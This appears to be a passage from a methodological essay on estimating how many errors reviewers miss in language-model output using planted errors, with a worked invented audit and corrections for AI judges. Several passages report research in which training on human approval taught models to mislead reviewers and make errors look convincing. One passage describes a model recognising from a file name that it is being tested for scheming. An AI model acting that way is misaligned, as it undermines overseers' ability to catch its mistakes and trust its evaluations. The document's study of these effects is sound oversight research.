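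The 39% is also imprecise because it is based on only six defects. The 95% interval would be 29% to 51% if the 71 results were independent. It widens to about 15% to 64% if we treat the six defects as a sample of possible defects and calculate the interval from their six catch rates. Testing more programmers on the same six defects would hardly narrow this wider interval.

### Errors people would have made anyway

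People who accept a wrong answer from an AI system might have reached the same answer without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined clinicians' treatment decisions in cases where an AI system was wrong. The clinicians were wrong in 38% of these cases when they worked alone and in 50% when they saw the AI's prediction, an increase of 12 percentage points.

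The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

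Both experiments are relevant to the doctors' messages, although neither tested how well people review a language model's writing. A doctor who missed the signs of a blood clot in an AI draft might or might not have recognised them when writing a reply from scratch. That difference matters to a hospital deciding whether AI drafts have made its replies less safe, but it doesn't affect a seeding estimate, because the doctor missed the error in the draft either way.

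### Whether a model's own flaws are harder to catch

The planted flaws in these studies mostly reflect people's ideas of which mistakes are easy to miss, and a model's natural flaws may be different. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives two reasons to expect natural flaws to be harder to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but both reasons could apply to other work that people find hard to judge.

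Training on human approval mainly removes the errors that people notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and people catch 80% of the easier half and 20% of the harder half. If training removes each error with the same probability that people catch it, 10 of the easier errors and 40 of the harder ones remain. Reviewers will then catch 16 of these 50, or 32%.

The reviewers will catch 50% of planted errors that have the original mix. The seeding estimate will then be 16/0.5 = 32 natural errors, which implies that 16 remain, when 34 actually do. The detectability ratio is 0.64, even though the planted errors perfectly matched the model's errors before training.

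AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a file name from which a model can tell that it is being tested for scheming, which would spoil the test. A reviewer used to human work might not think to check for this. An expert asked to plant realistic errors might not think of it either, so such a flaw could be missing from both the reviewer's list and the planted set.

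These are arguments rather than measurements of a ratio, and some unusual AI mistakes may be easy to spot because they look odd. But the way researchers choose planted errors can push the ratio in the same direction. Dong and colleagues discarded planted scores if identifying the error required knowledge from outside the video. This was reasonable because it gave the experts a fair chance of finding each error.

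Natural errors don't meet that condition. One video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI judge flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one of them said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Comparing the experts' lists would not have revealed this error. Planting errors that the experts could verify from the video would not have measured how often they missed errors like this one.

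Reviewers may also overlook omissions. Litvak's AI reviewers missed several deletions, and *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify in clinical notes. In Biro and colleagues' test, the error in the child's diabetic emergency case was partly an omission, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged it, according to Medical Economics. If planted errors are mainly wrong statements, the results will probably overstate how well reviewers notice what a model has left out.

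### Why the rates can't be averaged

The table compares the five tests of people reviewing work with known flaws. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Study | Reviewers | Known flaws | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Contractors listing faults in summaries | Usually one per misleading summary | 27% alone, 45% with AI criticisms | 27% of criticisms alone, 29% with AI |
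| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors reviewing Python code | Subtle bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed | Far fewer than the AI critics | Far fewer than the AI critics |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors editing draft messages | 4 faulty drafts out of 18 | About 33% | – |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts checking AI scores | 26 wrong scores | 44% | 10% of correct scores |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers using a coding agent | 6 silent defects, 71 attempts | 39% | – |

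The four catch rates for people without extra AI help average about 36%, but that figure doesn't describe any real group of reviewers. Each researcher chose how difficult the flaws would be to catch, and a simple average counts a study with four errors in messages to patients as much as one with 26 wrong scores. Weighting each study by its number of judgements would just give the most influence to the study that asked the most people about the most items. The flaws also ranged from rare to very common across the studies, which can change how carefully people look.

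A catch also meant something different in each test. Saunders's reviewers had to describe the flaw, Dong's experts only had to disagree with a score, and the doctors and programmers had to correct the work. If Dissanayake and colleagues had counted every defect that people recognised, their catch rate would have been at least 42% instead of 39%. The false-alarm rates aren't comparable either, because Saunders and colleagues' figure is a share of the criticisms people made, while Dong and colleagues' is a share of the correct scores people saw.

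Even on the same task, a catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The EduPanel experts' 44% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate correspond to a *d*′ of about 1.13 in the signal detection model described earlier. With the same sensitivity, experts who rejected only 2% of correct scores would catch about 18% of the wrong ones, while experts who rejected 25% of correct scores would catch about 68%.

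Finally, reviewers have to agree on what counts as a flaw. *One note in three* (2026) used AI models to check suspected natural errors in clinical notes written by three other, deployed AI systems. Changing only the instructions to the checking model raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the same strict instructions, one family of models found a failure in 27.8% of the notes and another in 54.8%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure that a doctor would have missed by passing every note unchanged.

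## Correcting an estimate and stating its range: a worked audit

In this invented example, an organisation wants to know how many errors its reviewers miss when they check a language model's answers about employment law. It takes 5,000 answers and plants 120 errors in them. Sixty are slips, which are wrong statements, such as the wrong deadline for an appeal. The other 60 are omissions, which leave out something the reader needs, such as an exception to a rule. The reviewers also report errors that nobody planted, and experts confirm 90 of these.

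| | Planted | Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Natural errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 60 | 48 | 80% | 60 |
| Omissions | 60 | 15 | 25% | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 63 | 52.5% | 90 |

### Estimating each type separately

The simplest estimate pools the two types. The reviewers caught 52.5% of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of the natural errors, the 90 they found came from a total of about 171 (90/0.525), and they missed about 81.

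Dividing each type by its own catch rate gives a higher total:

60/0.80 + 30/0.25 = 75 + 120 = 195

By this estimate the reviewers missed 105 natural errors, or 54%.

The two totals differ because the pooled catch rate is an average for equal numbers of slips and omissions, a mix that only the planted errors have. If the separate estimates are right, 62% of the natural errors are omissions, and because reviewers seldom catch omissions, they caught only 46% of the natural errors (90/195). The high share of omissions isn't apparent from the reviewers' own list, which contains twice as many slips as omissions.

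Pooling can also make the estimate too high. If the 90 natural errors had been 80 slips and 10 omissions, the pooled estimate would still be 171, but the separate estimates for the two types would add up to 140. The two methods agree if natural errors have the same mix of types as planted ones, or if reviewers catch every type at the same rate. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* caught the four types of error at similar rates, so allowing for type hardly changed the estimate.

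Litvak proposes using the same calculation to find out which errors are most common in real psychology papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of one type of error, one would assume there are ten times as many as they found.

The calculation depends on sorting the errors correctly. In *To Err Is Human*, an AI model sorted the mistakes by type, and people judged its choices right 84% of the time. If the organisers in the invented audit misfiled 5 of the 60 slips as omissions, the estimate would rise from 195 to 209.

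Using more types of error also leaves fewer planted errors of each type. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used four types at three levels of severity and planted each combination once in nearly all of the 15 papers in each field, which gives about 15 errors per combination per field. A reviewer who catches 4 out of 15 could have a true catch rate from 11% to 52%.

Two types with 60 errors each are more manageable, but chance still makes the estimate uncertain. If the results are independent, the 95% interval for the total of 195 runs from about 140 to 280. Most of the uncertainty comes from the omissions, because reviewers caught only 15 of the planted ones.

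### Allowing for planted errors that are too easy or too hard

Separate estimates correct for the mix of types, but planted omissions may still be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. To allow for this, the organisers divide 195 by the detectability ratio, *r*:

| Detectability ratio | Natural errors | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 390 | 300 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 244 | 154 | 63% |
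| 1.0 | 195 | 105 | 54% |
| 1.2 | about 163 | about 73 | 45% |

If the ratio is the same for both types, it can't be much higher than 1.2 in this audit, because at 1.25 the reviewers would be catching every natural slip. But the two types can have different ratios. With 0.9 for slips and 0.5 for omissions, the estimate is 83 slips and 240 omissions, or 323 natural errors in total.

We can't estimate the ratio from the planted errors. The reviewers should find about 90 natural errors, with the same numbers of slips and omissions, whether there are 195 in total and the ratio is 1 or there are 390 and the ratio is 0.5. Planting more errors wouldn't help us tell which is true.

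Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found a ratio of about 0.5, much lower than the figure of about 0.96 for AI reviewers of chip designs. They studied a system that decides whether to show or withhold a language model's answers to questions about a database. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The system withheld every answer with one of the four kinds that fixed rules could detect, and 70% to 90% of those with the kinds that needed an AI judge. Overall, it withheld 89% of the answers with planted errors, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

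Dividing 43.7% by 89% gives a ratio of about 0.49. The system also withheld 35.7% of correct answers, so it probably withheld many of the wrong ones for reasons unrelated to the error, and the true ratio may be lower. But the researchers planted only the kinds of error that the system's checks were meant to catch, so an organisation that plants a wider range should get a ratio closer to 1.

### Evidence about the ratio

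Natural errors that surface after the review, such as through complaints, can rule out high ratios. Suppose users later report 140 real errors that the reviewers missed. With the 90 already found, there are at least 230, so the ratio can't be above 195/230, or about 0.85, if the measured catch rates are right. A small number of complaints proves little, because users may never notice that an answer left something out.

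The most direct evidence comes from experts who search a random sample of the answers for every error, with no time limit. Suppose they examine 500 of the 5,000 answers and find 28 natural errors, 9 of which the reviewers had reported. The reviewers caught 32% of these errors, compared with the 46% expected from the planted ones, a ratio of about 0.70.

Estimating the ratio precisely requires experts to examine many answers. With only 28 errors, the ratio could be from about 0.39 to 1.10, even ignoring the uncertainty in the planted catch rates. If the experts examined 2,000 answers and found errors at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 0.52 to 0.89.

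Experts miss errors too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently check 80 computer-generated test conversations with an AI ordering agent. One marked 15 conversations as defective and the other 9, with 8 in common. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. If the experts in the invented audit found only half of the errors the reviewers had missed, the 500 answers contained 47 errors instead of 28, and the ratio is about 0.41. The ratio from an expert search is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

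A cheaper option is to have a second team review the same answers and compare the two lists. If the overlap gives an estimate of 260 natural errors, the ratio is 195/260, or 0.75. Overlap estimates are usually too low, so the true ratio is probably lower still. For the same reason, an overlap estimate of 195 would not confirm that the ratio is 1. (If the teams have different specialities, the ratio may instead look too low.)

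The organisers can also train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to tell planted errors from natural ones. If it succeeds, the two kinds differ in some way, perhaps in their wording. That is a good reason to look for clues that might help reviewers, but it doesn't show which kind is harder to catch. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that the ratio is near 1, since errors can look alike and still differ in difficulty.

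The classifier test is also limited to natural errors that somebody has found, so for a fair comparison the organisers should use only planted errors that the reviewers caught. Even then, the result doesn't cover the natural errors that everyone missed, which could be quite different.

### Confirming reports before counting them

False alarms inflate the estimate most when they involve types of error that reviewers seldom catch. Suppose the reviewers in the audit reported 120 natural errors, and experts rejected 10 of the slips and 20 of the omissions. Counting all 120 would have raised the estimate from 195 to 288. Each false slip adds 1.25 errors to the estimate, but each false omission adds four, because the organisers divide the number of omissions by their catch rate of 0.25.

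Experts can also reject correct reports. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, warns that discarding doubtful reports can raise precision without showing how many of the discarded reports were correct. If experts reject a tenth of the correct reports, the estimate will be a tenth too low.

The organisers can correct for this by mixing in the reports of planted errors without telling the experts which they are. They then count a planted error as caught only if the experts accept the report. If the experts wrongly reject reports of planted and natural errors at the same rate, the catch rate and the number of confirmed natural errors fall by the same proportion, so the estimate stays right.

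### Correcting the share of flagged answers

Confirming every report is impractical when an AI judge checks huge numbers of answers. If the judge simply passes or flags each answer, the organisers can correct the share it flags. They need its catch rate per answer, *c*, and its false alarm rate, *f*, which is the share of sound answers it flags. If *π* is the true share of flawed answers, the judge will flag a share

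*p* = *cπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

*π* = (*p* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the judge must do better than guessing, so *c* must be larger than *f*.

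For example, suppose a judge flags 180 of 1,000 answers, and tests show that it flags 70% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. The true share of flawed answers is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or about 13%. That is about 133 flawed answers, of which the judge caught 93 and missed 40. Its other 87 flags were false alarms. Dividing 18% by 70%, which ignores false alarms, would have given 26%.

The correction is very sensitive to the detectability ratio. If the 70% catch rate comes from planted flaws and the ratio is 0.5, the judge catches only 35% of natural flaws. The estimate then rises from 13% to 0.08/0.25, or 32%.

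In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out an interval that includes the uncertainty in *c* and *f*. If the rates in the example came from 100 flawed and 100 sound answers, the interval for the share of flawed answers would be about 2% to 22%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false alarm rate, because most of the answers are sound. Testing the judge on more sound answers than flawed ones would therefore be better. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how many of each to use.

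They also tested the correction on human votes about which of two AI answers was better. It brought the bias close to zero for all six models they examined, but none of the seven AI judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on another benchmark. An organisation that already has a few hundred expert labels from a random sample should therefore check whether it needs the AI judge's results.

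The correction assumes that the judge catches flaws and raises false alarms at the same rates in the test set as in the answers under review. The share of flawed answers can differ between the two sets. But the judge's rates may differ between models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured *c* − *f* for the same AI judge on two models' answers to biology questions. It was 0.38 for one model and 0.09, barely better than guessing, for the other. In one comparison, using one model's rates to correct both made the better model look clearly worse. Fiedler recommends reporting *c* − *f* for each model and how much it differs between them.

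*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to judging whether two reviewers' comments make the same point, which overlap estimates also require. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. Because it wrongly matched about 3% of dissimilar pairs, they set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever it matched a smaller percentage of pairs than that.

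The correction is useless if the judge flags nothing, because when *p* is zero the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true share is. The automatic quality check on Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent failed none of 100 conversations in which a person confirmed 23 defects. The AI judge behind the check could detect such problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the check. A result of zero is therefore a reason to look first for a fault in the system.

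### Errors that nobody catches

Suppose the organisers had also planted 20 answers that accept a false assumption in the question, and the reviewers had caught none of them and reported no natural errors of that type. The estimate for that type would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The results would look the same whether the 5,000 answers contained no such errors or a thousand. Giving the type more weight wouldn't help, because any weight multiplied by zero catches is still zero.

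Pooling the three types gives an arbitrary estimate. The pooled count would be 63 caught out of 140 planted errors, for an estimate of 200 natural errors. If the organisers had planted 60 false assumptions instead of 20, the estimate would be 257, even though the natural errors were the same.

The 1977 report *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* has a similar example, in which a debugger finds none of the hard bugs and the table gives "no estimate" for them. The report suggests that the total can still be estimated if someone already knows what share of the bugs are easy. If the share is 60%, an estimate of 1,200 easy bugs implies 2,000 bugs altogether. But records of past reviews can't supply that share for errors that reviewers never find. Litvak expects the calculation by type to fail for real papers for the same reason.

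Errors that no reviewer can see still matter, because someone who relies on an answer can lose a case over a missing exception that no reviewer could have noticed. If a developer also uses the reviewers' ratings to train the model, these errors are likely to make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

Ordinary correction already shifts the remaining errors towards omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examines lists of acceptable answers written by language models, and argues that review removes wrong entries, which are visible, but leaves omissions in place. In the invented audit, 62% of the natural errors were omissions before the review. After the organisers correct the 90 errors the reviewers found, 15 slips and 90 omissions remain, so omissions make up 86% of what is left. Any errors that nobody can catch remain.

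Training on approval has the same effect, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, and it can also reward a model for making its errors more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers before and after such training. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common. Both results are what we would expect if training on approval makes flaws harder to see, but neither shows that errors with a catch rate of zero increased.

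An AI reviewer's blind spots can also hide harm done by training. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a small model answer maths problems and a second model accept or reject each answer without the answer key. They then retrained the small model on corrected versions of the rejected answers, so errors that the second model accepted were never corrected. By the second model's judgement, about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong throughout the experiment, while the true share ranged from 14% to 32%. The training made the small model worse in general, so the experiment doesn't show that its errors moved into the blind spot.

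Rajput and colleagues also found that errors became harder to catch as the models that made them improved. The same reviewing model accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model they tested and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large.

### What to report

Without evidence about the detectability ratio, the organisers of the invented audit can't justify reporting a single number. If they consider ratios from 0.5 to 1.2 plausible and also allow for chance, their estimate ranges from about 120 to 570 natural slips and omissions, of which the reviewers missed 25% to 84%. Even the lowest estimates may be reason enough to check the answers again.

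A report on an audit like this must state:

- who reviewed the items, what instructions they had, and how common the planted errors were
- how the organisers made and selected the planted errors, and how many of each type the reviewers caught
- how many reports of natural errors the experts confirmed, and how many they rejected
- the estimate for each type and for the total, with an interval for chance
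- the range of detectability ratios the organisers consider plausible, their reasons, and the estimates at both ends
- for any corrected share of flawed items, the catch rate and false alarm rate behind it, and which items those rates came from
- which types of error nobody caught, and that their number is unknown
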